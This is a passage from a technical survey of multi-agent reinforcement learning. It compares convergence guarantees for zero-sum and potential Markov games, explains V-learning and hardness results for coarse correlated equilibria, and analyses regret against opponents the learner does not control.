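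Both players see the same states and, because the game is zero-sum, know each other's payoffs. If they start with the same estimates, their value tables stay identical without any messages, and covers end for both at the same time. These players need slightly more information than those of Sayin and colleagues, since each must know that the game is zero-sum and how many actions the opponent has.

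The table compares guarantees for the policies in use after $t$ rounds. It includes a 2021 method by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues that, according to Cai and colleagues, needs some coordination between the players and some prior knowledge of the game. The last row covers one-state games in which the players see each other's actions, a setting that Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) study in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*.

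| Method | Opponent's actions | Error bound | Factor by which $t$ must grow to cut the bound to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Hidden | $t^{-1/8}$ | 100 million |
| Cai and colleagues | Hidden | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ | Over a billion |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | Hidden | $t^{-1/8}$ | 100 million |
| Zhang | Hidden | $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 |
| Hait and colleagues (one state) | Visible | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 |

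Zhang's full bound, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

$$(A+B)\left(\frac{L+1}{(1-\gamma)^{9}\,(t+1)}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions and $L$ is the longest expected time to get from any state to any other. With two actions each, $\gamma=0.9$ and $L=15$, the bound falls to 1 after about four trillion rounds, in a game whose values range from 0 to 10. The model-based method with a generative model has a bound of about 40,000 samples for the same accuracy if the game has ten states. Neither figure predicts how long a real run would take, because both leave out unknown constants, but the gap between them is very large.

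$L$ must be finite whatever policies the players use, so every state has to keep recurring. This also rules out many games, including Go, where positions don't recur.

The comparison with a generative model mixes the effect of hidden actions with the benefit of sampling any state. One-state games isolate the effect of hidden actions. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues proved in *The Harder Path* (2025) that when actions are hidden, last-iterate learning must be slower than the $t^{-1/2}$ rate that averaged policies can reach. The best possible last-iterate rate is $t^{-1/4}$ for guarantees that hold with high probability and $t^{-1/3}$ for the expected error. Since a Markov game can have just one state, Zhang's dependence on $t$ is also the best possible for a high-probability guarantee.

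When a player is near its equilibrium policy, its opponent's rewards give almost no information about which action is better. In matching pennies, if B shows heads 49 per cent of the time, A averages −0.02 from heads and 0.02 from tails. Individual payoffs are 1 or −1, so A needs roughly 10,000 rounds to tell which is better if it learns only from its own rewards. If B shows heads 49.9 per cent of the time, A needs about a million. If A can see B's coin, it can learn all four payoffs in as few as four rounds and work out that it should show heads half the time, whatever B is doing.

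With visible actions, the high-probability rate improves to $t^{-1/2}$. Hait and colleagues reach it with an algorithm that repeatedly estimates the payoff table and solves the estimated game, with a bonus for randomising. They had to overcome a difficulty that a single learner doesn't face. To judge a pair of actions, the players need to know what each could gain by deviating, and they can learn this only by trying pairs that may be much worse. In simulated security games, their algorithm converged faster than methods that ignore the opponent's actions. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives a method whose error also grows as slowly as possible with the number of actions, up to logarithmic factors.

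### Potential games

General-sum games are harder still. Under a complexity assumption, Yorulmaz and colleagues show that independent learners cannot compute even an accurate coarse correlated equilibrium of every discounted Markov game in polynomial time. Potential games are an important exception. In a Markov potential game, a single function $\Phi$ of the state and the joint policy records what any agent gains by changing its own policy:

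$$\Phi\big(s,(\mu^i,\pi^{-i})\big)-\Phi\big(s,(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\big)=V^{i,(\mu^i,\pi^{-i})}(s)-V^{i,(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})}(s)$$

This must hold for every state, every agent and every choice of policies. In a common-reward game, $\Phi$ is simply the value that all the agents share. But the agents' rewards can also differ. The radio game between rival transmitters has this potential function:

| | B low | B high |
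|---|---|---|
| **A low** | 0 | 1 |
| **A high** | 1 | 0 |

If A switches from low to high power while B uses low, A's payoff rises from 4 to 5 and $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1. If B then switches to high power, B's payoff and $\Phi$ both fall from 1 to 0.

Because $\Phi$ and agent $i$'s value change by the same amount whenever agent $i$ changes its policy, they have the same slope with respect to that policy. If every agent takes a gradient step on its own value, together they take one gradient step on $\Phi$. In the radio game, if A uses high power with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, then $\Phi=p+q-2pq$. A's slope is $1-2q$, the difference between its average payoffs from high and low power. Starting from $p=0.4$ and $q=0.3$, one step with $\eta=0.1$ gives $p=0.44$ and $q=0.32$, and $\Phi$ rises from 0.46 to 0.478. After 13 steps, A always uses high power and B always uses low.

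The steps have to be small. If both transmitters start at low power and each jumps to its best reply, both switch to high power, then back to low, and so on forever, while $\Phi$ stays at 0.

In practice, learners also have to estimate these slopes. Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, note that earlier gradient methods needed a simulator or communication between the agents to do this. In their own method, each agent sees only the state and its own rewards. It updates the values of its own actions quickly and moves its policy slowly towards the action that currently looks best, mixing in some random play. Sayin and colleagues did the opposite, updating policies quickly and state values slowly. Slow policy updates make sense in a potential game because each agent's induced decision problem barely changes while the agent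 estimates it, and small policy changes increase $\Phi$.

Maheshwari and colleagues proved that the policies converge with probability 1 to the set of Nash equilibria, but gave no convergence rate. Agents can use different step sizes and do not need to know that other agents exist.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, extended independent learning to agents that can't see the full state. Each agent has its own local state, which depends only on its own actions, so the agents affect one another only through rewards. A transmitter's local state could include a battery that drains according to its own power level, but not the congestion of a shared band. This restriction also makes potential games easier to recognise, because the whole game has a potential function if the one-step rewards have one at every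 step. That need not be true when agents influence each other's states.

The agents cannot remember everything, so each one bases its policy on its most recent observations and actions. This works if filter stability holds, meaning that the relevance of old information shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. If that proportion is one half, anything that happened before the last seven steps has an effect below 1 per cent. An agent with four possible observations and two actions then has about a million possible seven-step histories to learn about, and each further step multiplies that number by eight.

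The algorithm estimates a model over these histories from each agent's own experience and gradually improves the policies. It provably reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. The data and computation it needs grow somewhat faster than any polynomial in the accuracy required, but not exponentially with the number of agents. In simulations of transmitters on a shared channel and of agents cooperating on a grid, the algorithm converged, and longer histories brought the result closer to an equilibrium.

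None of these guarantees ensures that the equilibrium will be good. In a common-reward game, independent learners can stop at a lower peak of $\Phi$, as they did in the climbing game when they ended up with 7 or 5 instead of 11. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the highest peak is difficult to find because $\Phi$ need not be concave, and that the standard tools for finding it require a model of the game and central coordination. When the agents' rewards differ, even the highest peak can be a poor outcome for the group. In the radio game, the transmitters receive 6 in total at either peak but 8 at (low, low), where $\Phi$ is lowest.

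## V-learning and the limits of independence with many players

Most games among three or more agents are neither zero-sum nor potential games, so the guarantees for those two classes do not apply. V-learning finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of any Markov game with finitely many states, actions and steps, without any agent seeing another's actions. It doesn't require states to recur or agents to agree on roles. Bai, Jin and Yu introduced the method in 2020 for two-player zero-sum games. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended it to any number of players, and Mao and Başar independently did much the same at about the same time.

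### What each agent does

Every agent runs the same program on its own data. For each state $s$ and step $h$, it stores a value $V_h(s)$, a count of its visits and a policy over its own actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the most an agent can still earn at step $h$ is $H+1-h$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Each value starts at that maximum, and each policy starts out uniform. On its $t$-th visit to state $s$ at step $h$, the agent does the following:

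1. **Act.** It draws an action from its policy for this state and step, receives a reward $r$ and sees the next state $s'$.
2. **Update the value.** It moves a running estimate towards the reward plus the next state's value plus a bonus $\beta_t$:

$$\tilde V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\tilde V_h(s)+\alpha_t\left[r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\right],\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t}$$

3. **Cap it.** It sets $V_h(s)$ to this estimate or to $H+1-h$, whichever is smaller.
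4. **Update the policy.** It computes a loss for the action it took, $(H-r-V_{h+1}(s'))/H$, and gives it to a bandit algorithm that looks after this one state and step. The bandit algorithm returns a new policy.

Suppose episodes have ten steps and transmitter A reaches the clear state at step 4 for the twelfth time. The learning rate is $11/22=0.5$. A uses high power, receives 0.5 and moves to a state with a value of 4. Adding a bonus of 0.5 gives a new estimate of 5. Averaging this with an old value of 6 gives 5.5, which is below the cap of 7. The loss for high power is $(10-0.5-4)/10=0.55$.

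The update does not use B's action, and A does not keep a separate value for each of its own actions. With 100 states and ten steps, A stores 1,000 values, however many other agents there are.

The bandit algorithm chooses the actions. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the one it picked. An *adversarial* bandit algorithm guarantees low regret even if the payoffs change arbitrarily between rounds. V-learning works with any such algorithm whose regret bound is good enough. One standard choice, Exp3-IX, keeps a running total $Z(a)$ of estimated losses for each action and picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta Z(a)}$. To make up for the losses it doesn't see, it divides each observed loss by the probability of the action. If A uses high power a quarter of the time and records a loss of 0.55, it adds 2.2 to the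 total for high power. Averaged over all visits, that comes to 0.55 per visit, as if A had seen the loss every time. (Exp3-IX also adds a small constant to the probability, so that a rare action cannot produce an enormous estimate.)

The convergence proof of independent Q-learning fails when other agents are also learning, but the bandit algorithm's regret guarantee still holds because it allows the payoffs to change.

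The learning rate gives more weight to recent visits. With ten steps per episode, the last ten of 100 visits to a state carry two-thirds of the weight, whereas a plain average would give them a tenth. This limits the error from early visits, when the value estimates for later states were still poor.

### Why the joint actions drop out of the bound

After $t$ visits to a state, the bandit algorithm's average regret is about $\sqrt{HA/t}$, where $A$ is the number of actions it chooses from and the factor $H$ comes from the uneven weights. This bound holds for any sequence of losses, so it doesn't depend on how many other agents influenced them or how many actions those agents had. The losses are expressed as fractions of $H$, so in units of reward the regret is $H$ times as large, or $\sqrt{H^3A/t}$. The bonus $\beta_t$ is the same size, which keeps the value estimates optimistic.

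Errors can add up over the $H$ steps of an episode, which gives $\sqrt{H^5A/t}$. In $K$ episodes, a state comes up at a given step about $K/S$ times on average, so the final error is about $\sqrt{H^5SA/K}$. Setting this equal to the accuracy $\varepsilon$ gives the number of episodes, up to constants and logarithms:

$$K\approx\frac{H^5\,S\,\max_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The bound takes the maximum over agents because the agent with the most actions learns most slowly. For two players with $A$ and $B$ actions, the larger number is at least half of $A+B$, so the bound grows with the sum rather than the product $AB$. The number of agents appears only inside a logarithm.

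With only two players, the extra powers of $H$ can outweigh what V-learning saves on joint actions. In a zero-sum game with ten steps and five actions per player, V-learning's bound is 20 times that of Nash-VI, which learns a joint table. V-learning's bound is smaller only if each player has more than $H^2$ actions, which is 100 here. The bonus also shrinks slowly: with ten steps and two actions, ignoring constants and logarithms, it does not fall below 1 until a state has had 2,000 visits. The 0.5 in the example above would therefore be far too small for a twelfth visit.

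Some agents can see a summary of what the others did. In electricity markets, for example, total demand may be public or easy to infer from prices. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) adapts V-learning to this case, assuming that each agent knows how its own reward depends on the total. After each step, an agent can then work out the immediate reward that each of its actions would have earned. It still cannot tell which state another action would have led to, so it estimates that part of the loss in the usual way. The extra information tightens the regret bounds when the totals are predictable, but the worst-case number of episodes grows with states, actions, steps and accuracy as before. In simulations of a power grid, users had less to gain by deviating than under earlier versions of V-learning.

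### Playing the result

V-learning's guarantee applies to a policy that the agents build from the training history, not to the policies they hold when training ends. The construction is much like the one in Bai, Jin and Yu's version of Nash Q-learning. An agent starts from a random training episode and, at every step, jumps to an earlier visit to the current state and plays the policy stored from it. Because V-learning looks up these visits by state alone, rather than by state and joint action as Nash Q-learning does, an agent needs only its own stored policies and random numbers.

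In a general-sum game, however, all the agents must draw the same random numbers. Suppose the transmitters in the radio game played (low, low), (low, high) and (high, low) equally often in past episodes. If they draw the same episode, they play the CCE from the first section and earn 3.33 each on average. If they draw separately, each uses high power a third of the time regardless of what the other does, so they sometimes play (high, high). Each then earns 3.11 on average but could earn 3.33 by always using high power, so their play is no longer an equilibrium.

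The agents need only one message before play, to share a random seed that lets them all make the same draws without further contact. But A can also use the seed to work out what B is about to do. If the draw is (low, low), A knows that B will use low power and can get 5 instead of 4. The CCE guarantee compares V-learning's policy only with policies that don't use the seed, though they may depend on everything that has happened in the episode so far. To cover an agent that sees its own recommended action and then changes it, Jin and colleagues use a stricter kind of bandit algorithm, and the number of episodes needed grows with $A^2$ instead of $A$.

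In two-player zero-sum games, the players can draw their own random numbers instead of sharing a seed, and the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. For these games, a small change to the algorithm also replaces the long history with one ordinary policy per player, although the players must exchange a few episode numbers at the end of training.

With many agents, storing the history takes much less memory than writing out a correlated policy in full. For 100 states, ten steps and twenty agents with five actions each, a table of joint probabilities would have about 95 quadrillion entries, while the history requires 100,000 numbers per episode across all the agents.

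### Simpler policies are harder to find

A policy that switches between policies from different points in training is awkward to inspect or hand over. A Markov policy is simpler because it depends only on the current state and step. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that agents can learn a Markov CCE without seeing each other's actions, but its algorithm, SPoCMAR, needs shared random bits during training as well.

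SPoCMAR works backwards from the last step. At each step, the agents run bandit algorithms, and their policy for that step becomes a random draw from the joint actions they played. Each agent stores only its own actions, and the shared bits make all the agents draw the same round. To get to hard-to-reach states, the agents replay joint policies that reached them before. This also requires shared bits, because those policies are correlated too. SPoCMAR treats states it has rarely visited as if they gave the maximum reward, and it stops when its latest policy no longer reaches new ones. The bound on the number of episodes is $H^{10}S^3\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^3$. With ten steps, the factor for $H$ alone is 100,000 times V-learning's.

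A stationary policy is simpler still, because it depends on the state but not on the step. In discounted games, finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard even with two players who take turns. PPAD is the class of search problems that amount to following a path from one known end to another. The other end must exist, but the path may be exponentially long and no known shortcut always works. When players take turns, only one acts in each state, so there is nothing to correlate and a CCE is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium.

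That explanation is incomplete. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which both players affect the rewards but only one affects the next state. Players can usefully correlate in these games, yet finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Efficient learning is possible in the same games if the players can draw a common random seed at the start and use it to choose among stationary policies.

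### Why low regret would solve a hard problem

V-learning needs shared random bits only because the policy it outputs is correlated. Agents in one-shot games don't need them, because the empirical distribution of their play approaches a CCE when they all use no-regret algorithms. Foster and colleagues asked whether the same is possible in Markov games if every agent runs the same algorithm.

Suppose the agents learn independently for $T$ episodes and all end up with low regret. They randomise separately in each episode, so their joint policy in that episode is a *product policy*. Playing the joint policy from a randomly chosen episode is then a CCE. Independent no-regret learning would therefore produce a CCE in the form of a list of $T$ product policies. Foster and colleagues proved that no efficient procedure can find such a list of Markov policies for every two-player game, even if it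 knows the whole game in advance, unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time.

The proof shows how to use such a procedure to find a Nash equilibrium of any two-player one-shot game, which is PPAD-hard:

1. Take a one-shot game $G$ in which each player has $n$ actions.
2. Build a Markov game that repeats $G$ for $n$ steps per episode, with rewards scaled down. The state records the players' previous actions.
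3. Run the procedure to get a list of $T$ product policies that together form a CCE.
4. For every policy on the list, every step and every state, check whether the two players' action probabilities are an approximate Nash equilibrium of $G$. With $n=10$ and $T=1{,}000$ there are a million cases to check, which a computer can do quickly.

At least one policy in the list must be close to a Nash equilibrium of $G$. Suppose none is. At the start of an episode, someone draws a policy from the list without telling the players which, but A sees B's actions through the states and can work out which policy is probably in use. For example, suppose the list has two equally likely policies, in which B plays a certain action 80 per cent and 20 per cent of the time. After B has played it three times in a row, A can be 98 per cent sure that the draw was the 80 per cent policy. A then knows roughly how B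 will play for the rest of the episode and can respond to it. Since none of the policies is close to a Nash equilibrium, at least one player gains a lot by doing this, which contradicts the list being a CCE.

The number of steps needed to infer the draw grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so players can work out the draw from a list of polynomial length if the episode is long enough. They may be unable to do this with V-learning's output, because writing it as a mixture of product policies may take up to $K^{KHS+1}$ of them. For 1,000 training episodes, ten steps and 100 states, that number has about three million digits, and no player could work out the draw from that many policies in ten steps.

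The problem is hard even though the states in step 2 reveal every action and the procedure in step 3 may be a central controller that runs both players. The bound still applies because the procedure must output policies in which the players randomise separately. A controller that may correlate the players' actions can find a CCE efficiently.

The proof also applies to V-learning, whose agents use little computation and play product Markov policies during training. If PPAD problems are hard, those training policies cannot give every agent low regret in all games, so V-learning needs the step that builds its final policy.

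If the listed policies may depend on the history, the argument needs a third player. With only two players, B could detect that A had deviated and punish it for the rest of the episode, so A would gain nothing by deviating. The third player acts as an adviser that picks one of the other two and suggests an action. It earns whatever that player would gain in $G$ by switching to the action, and that player loses the same amount. Whatever the other two do, some advice earns at least zero, so they cannot punish the adviser. This version assumes that randomised algorithms can't solve PPAD problems efficiently either. Foster and colleagues left open whether the problem stays hard for two players with history-dependent policies.

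### Unknown games with many players

The argument above does not rule out success by a learner with unlimited computing power, but if the game is unknown, the learner must also gather data. Foster and colleagues proved that in games with $m$ players, any procedure that outputs a list of product policies with low regret for every player needs a number of queries exponential in $m$, unless the list itself is exponentially long. This result does not depend on any unproven assumption about PPAD.

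Each query goes to a stronger generative model than usual, which returns the exact transition probabilities and every player's reward for a given state, step and joint action, not just a sample. Even a central controller with a perfect simulator would need exponentially many queries. In the games used for the proof, the numbers of states, steps and actions per player grow only polynomially with $m$. When the number of players is fixed, this obstacle disappears, since a learner can estimate the whole game and then search for the list, however long the search takes.

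With twenty transmitters, a single operator could run V-learning and find a CCE in a number of episodes that hardly depends on the number of transmitters. If the operator instead wanted the CCE as a short list of policies in which each transmitter randomises separately, in some games it would have to query exponentially many joint actions. One-shot games don't have this difference, because each player can reach low regret in a number of rounds that does not grow with the number of players.

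The problem goes away if the agents share random bits during play. They can run V-learning for the first $T^{2/3}$ episodes and play its output for the rest, which gives each of them a regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$. With a million episodes, they would learn during the first 10,000. Foster and colleagues conclude that, with shared randomness, there is almost no difference between learning with low regret and computing an equilibrium.

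### Weaker benchmarks

The hardness results measure regret against every possible policy, including history-dependent ones. An easier target is low regret against Markov policies only. Foster and colleagues give a small game that shows how weak this target can be. It has one state and two steps. B picks one of two actions at random and repeats it in the second step. A earns ½ in the first step if B picked action 1, whatever A does, and ½ in the second step if its action matches B's. Every Markov policy earns ½ on average. But A can infer B's action from its first reward, and a policy that uses this information earns ¾ on average. An agent with no regret against Markov policies could therefore earn a third less than the best policy.

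It is unclear whether independent learners can reach even the easier target. Foster and colleagues credit a 2022 algorithm by Liad Erez and colleagues with low regret against Markov policies when the game is known. Yorulmaz and colleagues, citing a 2025 version of the Erez paper, say the result covers only games in which agents affect each other's losses but not the transitions. According to *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the question is still open for general games that continue indefinitely and give agents only partial feedback.

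### Discounted games

The hard games above need long episodes because a player needs time to work out the draw and then benefit from it. Discounting makes distant rewards count for little, so only a limited number of steps matters. In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues used this limit to give what appears to be the first radically uncoupled algorithm with a better-than-exponential guarantee for all discounted general-sum games. Each agent has low regret against all policies, including history-dependent ones.

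In a game with $H$ steps, the algorithm has each agent adjust its policy after every episode using its Q-values, assuming that the next episode's Q-values will resemble the latest ones. The learning rate is smallest at the first step and grows towards the last. With two steps and ten million episodes, it is about 0.0001 at the first step and 0.1 at the second. Policies at early steps therefore change so slowly that the mix of states reaching later steps stays nearly constant. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich had one player learn slowly and the other quickly in zero-sum games. Here every agent learns slowly at early steps and quickly at later ones, so no agent needs a special role.

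After $T$ episodes, the error is at most a constant times $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. To cut this bound to a tenth, $T$ must grow by these factors:

| Steps per episode | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 |
| 2 | 215 |
| 5 | 215,000 |
| 10 | 22 billion |

Each extra step multiplies the factor by ten. In a discounted game, the agents cut the episode off once the remaining steps barely matter, and the number of steps they keep grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. The number of episodes is then *quasi-polynomial* in $1/\varepsilon$, meaning that its exponent grows logarithmically. This growth is slower than exponential but still impractical. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agents keep 51 steps, and the bound exceeds $10^{66}$ episodes even if its constant is 1.

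These figures assume full feedback. With partial feedback, each agent has to estimate its Q-values from its own experience. All the agents hold their policies fixed for a block of episodes, so that no agent's induced decision problem changes during the block, and each agent averages the costs that followed each of its actions. The agents also keep trying every action occasionally, and the guarantee requires that these policies reach every state with at least some minimum probability.

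In four small games, including a routing game and a three-player public-goods game, the amount agents could gain by deviating shrank under both full and partial feedback. The runs took 1,000 episodes with full feedback and 500,000 with partial feedback, far fewer than the numbers given by the bounds. Every state in these games came up at least 5 per cent of the time whatever the players did, so the experiments provide little evidence about games with states that are hard to reach.

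Yorulmaz and colleagues also showed that a polynomial-time method is unlikely to exist. They proved that if the standard PPAD problem takes exponential time, then for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a CCE to inverse-polynomial accuracy as a list of polynomially many product Markov policies. This assumption is stronger than assuming that the PPAD problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. As in the undiscounted case, the result also applies to central controllers.

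The proof adapts the repeated game of Foster and colleagues. If the list has polynomial length, a player can work out which entry was drawn in a number of steps that grows with $\log n$, so it is enough to repeat the one-shot game for that many steps. Discounting over so few steps shrinks the player's gain only by a polynomial factor, so the gain is still larger than a sufficiently accurate CCE would allow.

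The algorithm does not exactly match the barrier, because there are growth rates between polynomial and the one it achieves. Yorulmaz and colleagues leave that gap open, and also ask whether agents could learn efficiently with something weaker than shared random bits.

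## Facing an opponent one does not control

V-learning's guarantees hold when every agent runs V-learning. A designer who controls only transmitter A cannot assume this, because B may keep one fixed policy, learn by its own method, or study A's algorithm and try to beat it. If B never plays sensibly, A may never see enough of the game to compute an equilibrium, so theorists ask for low regret instead of an equilibrium. Regret also measures how much A would gain from seeing B's actions.

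Two players, A and B, play $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Each player usually commits to a policy at the start of an episode. B may know the game, A's algorithm and everything A did in earlier episodes.

### Three benchmarks

The regret defined in the first section compares A with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Theorists call it external regret. **Nash-value regret** asks for less. It compares A's rewards with $V^\star$, the value of the zero-sum game:

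$$\text{NR}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_1^\star(s_1^k)-V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1^k)\right]$$

Here $\mu^k$ and $\nu^k$ are the two players' policies in episode $k$, and $s_1^k$ is the starting state. A learner with low Nash-value regret is hard to exploit, but it may pass up easy wins. Liu, Wang and Jin give the example of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays rock for the first half and paper for the second. Over 100 rounds, always playing paper would have won 50 points. The value of the game is 0, so a player who chose at random and broke even would have no Nash-value regret.

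Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, a paper from February, propose a benchmark between these two. **Empirical Nash-value regret** replaces $V^\star$ with the value of a game in which B, at each state, may use only the action probabilities it really used there during the $K$ episodes:

$$V_h^{\text{emp}}(s)=\max_{x}\;\min_{\nu\in\{\nu_h^1(\cdot\mid s),\dots,\nu_h^K(\cdot\mid s)\}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim x,\,b\sim\nu}\left[r_h(s,a,b)+V_{h+1}^{\text{emp}}(s')\right]$$

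The rock-paper-scissors opponent used only "always rock" and "always paper". Playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third wins 1/3 of a point per round on average against either, so the benchmark is 33 points. If B never changes its policy, empirical Nash-value regret equals external regret. But if B had played scissors once, the empirical value, and so the benchmark, would have dropped to 0, even though always playing paper would still have won 49 points.

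In games with more than two players, or where rewards are not opposed, A can treat all the other players as a single opponent trying to minimise A's reward. Tian and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the others may collude. The value is then the most A can guarantee itself whatever the others do, which may be very little. In the radio game between rivals, it is 1 per slot, which A secures by always using low power.

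### A lock with a secret combination

Tian and colleagues proved that if B's actions are hidden, A's external regret can be at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^H K},\;K\right\}$$

A may lose a constant amount in each episode until the number of episodes reaches about $2^H$. The games in the proof are small, with at most two states per step, two actions for A and four for B.

The construction works like a combination lock. The combination is a string of bits $x_1,x_2,\dots$ that stays the same in every episode. Each step has a good state and a bad state, labelled 0 and 1, and B draws afresh in every episode which label is the good one. At step $h$, the right action is $x_h$ in a good state labelled 0 and the opposite bit in a good state labelled 1. The right action takes A to the next good state. The wrong one takes A to a bad state, and A then stays in bad states for the rest of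 the episode, whatever it does. The only reward comes at the end, and it is slightly more likely if A is in a good state.

Because B shuffles the labels, A sees a random sequence of 0s and 1s whether or not it has made a mistake. Its only clue is a noisy reward at the end, which depends on the whole combination at once. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 combinations, so A's task is like finding the best of that many slot machines. Yet one fixed policy, which follows the combination, does best in every episode, so the benchmark is high. More computing power doesn't help because A lacks information.

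This game is hard for A only because A cannot see B's actions. B has four actions. It can keep the label, switch it, or let A's action decide between these in one of two ways. B lets A decide only when A is in the good state. If A could see B's actions, it would therefore know at each step whether it was still in the good state, and it could work out nearly the whole 20-bit combination, one bit at a time, in a few dozen episodes.

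### Settling for the Nash value

Tian and colleagues then show that hidden actions leave a weaker goal within reach. They adapt V-learning, whose update never uses B's action. With the original settings, their regret bound is useless against an arbitrary opponent. They add a parameter $G\ge1$ that makes A forget faster, and the bound on Nash-value regret becomes, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\sqrt{G\,H^5SAK}+\frac{KH}{G}$$

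where $S$ is the number of states per step and $A$ the number of A's actions. With $G=1$, as in ordinary V-learning, the second term is $KH$, which is all the reward there is to win. A larger $G$ shrinks that term but makes the estimates noisier. With ten steps per episode, the latest of 100 visits to a state carries 10 per cent of the weight at $G=1$ and half of it at $G=10$. The best compromise, for large enough $K$, gives

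$$H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$$

Leaving out the other factors, a $K^{2/3}$ regret bound gives 10,000 over a million episodes, where a $\sqrt K$ bound gives 1,000. To cut the average regret per episode to a tenth, A needs 1,000 times as many episodes under the first bound and 100 times as many under the second. The first bound, however, doesn't depend on how many actions B has or how many opponents B stands for. A also needs far less memory than in self-play, because it never has to assemble a final policy from its training history.

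### When seeing the actions is not enough

Seeing B's actions makes the combination lock easy for A, but Liu, Wang and Jin proved that it does not, in general, let a learner compete with the best fixed policy. In their games, A and B take turns determining the next state, and on B's turns its action specifies that state. Seeing the action therefore gives A no information beyond the next state itself.

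One hard case again uses a secret sequence, with one correct action out of four at each turn. B remembers whether A has made a mistake but shows A the same state either way until the end, when it picks a state with a reward of 1 if A made no mistakes. Ten turns allow 1,048,576 sequences, and again only the last reward is informative. B follows the same history-dependent policy throughout.

In the other hard case, B has $H$ policies that depend only on the current state and step, and secretly draws one at random for each episode. The regret against the best fixed Markov policy is still at least on the order of $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$.

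A lacks B's policy here, so Liu, Wang and Jin next let B reveal it after every episode. Their algorithm treats each of A's deterministic Markov policies as one option in a very long list:

1. A draws a policy from its current distribution over the list and plays the episode.
2. B reveals its policy. A has counted how joint actions lead to next states, so it can estimate how every policy on the list would have done against B, with a bonus for joint actions it has rarely seen.
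3. A raises the probability of the policies that would have done well.

Even if B's policies depend on the history, external regret then grows as $\sqrt{H^4S^2ABK}$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two players' numbers of actions. With 100 states, ten steps and five actions, the list contains $5^{1000}$ policies, a number with 699 digits. Its length affects the regret only through its logarithm, but makes the algorithm impossible to run as written. Liu, Wang and Jin also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve low regret here unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, which is thought unlikely. Their proof applies even if A knows the game and B uses only a small, known set of Markov policies.

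Revealed policies also stop helping if the benchmark includes history-dependent policies and B has many policies to choose from. Suppose a game has one state, and A earns 1 for matching B's action at the last step and nothing before. In each episode B plays a fresh random string of 0s and 1s, so A can only guess and wins half the time on average. But a history-dependent policy chosen in hindsight can memorise the strings, recognise each one from its earlier actions, and match the last. With 30 steps and 1,000 episodes, almost certainly no two strings share their first 29 actions, so this policy wins every time and A's regret is about 500. If B draws from a limited set of policies, a second algorithm achieves low regret against all policies, provided the number of different policies B has used grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$.

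### Getting from $K^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt K$ without seeing B

Tian and colleagues' rate is the same whether B changes its policy constantly or never, although A could reach $\sqrt K$ against a fixed opponent. The February 2026 paper closes this gap with a version of V-learning that divides the visits to each state into epochs. Each epoch is $1+\eta$ times as long as the one before, and A restarts its bandit algorithm at the beginning of each. The last epoch holds roughly a share $\eta$ of all the visits, so when $\eta$ is small the bandit algorithm uses only recent visits.

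The right $\eta$ depends on how restless B is, which A cannot see. A therefore starts with the longest memory the analysis allows and compares its own optimistic estimates with the rewards it actually receives. If the shortfall grows larger than a fixed opponent could plausibly cause, B must have changed, and A restarts. After enough restarts it also tries a run with a shorter memory. The regret, measured against the empirical Nash value, is on the order of

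$$\min\left\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\;\sqrt{LK}\right\}$$

where $L$ is one more than the number of times B switches policy, and $C$ adds up how far B's play strays from a single reference policy. Over a million episodes, and ignoring the other factors, a B that never changes costs A about 1,000, and one that switches four times about 2,200. At 99 switches the second expression reaches 10,000, the same as $K^{2/3}$, and counting switches no longer helps.

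The worst case stayed at $K^{2/3}$ until November 2026, when Liu, Luo and colleagues published a second paper that explains why and removes the obstacle. Suppose a state always gives a reward of 1 for the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 0 for the last 10,000, because B has changed its behaviour. An average over all visits is still above 0.98 at the end. Over those last 10,000 episodes, A's estimates add up to about 9,950 points, none of which A receives. A therefore keeps learning from badly outdated values at the step before. A shorter memory fixes this but makes A relearn its decisions from fewer samples. With a memory of $W$ episodes, A loses about $W$ points to stale estimates and about $K/\sqrt W$ to relearning. The two losses balance at $W=K^{2/3}$, where the total is also about $K^{2/3}$.

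The paper uses this to prove that epoch V-learning with any $\eta$ fixed in advance can suffer regret on the order of $K^{2/3}$. This limit applies only to that method, and the paper's own algorithm does better.

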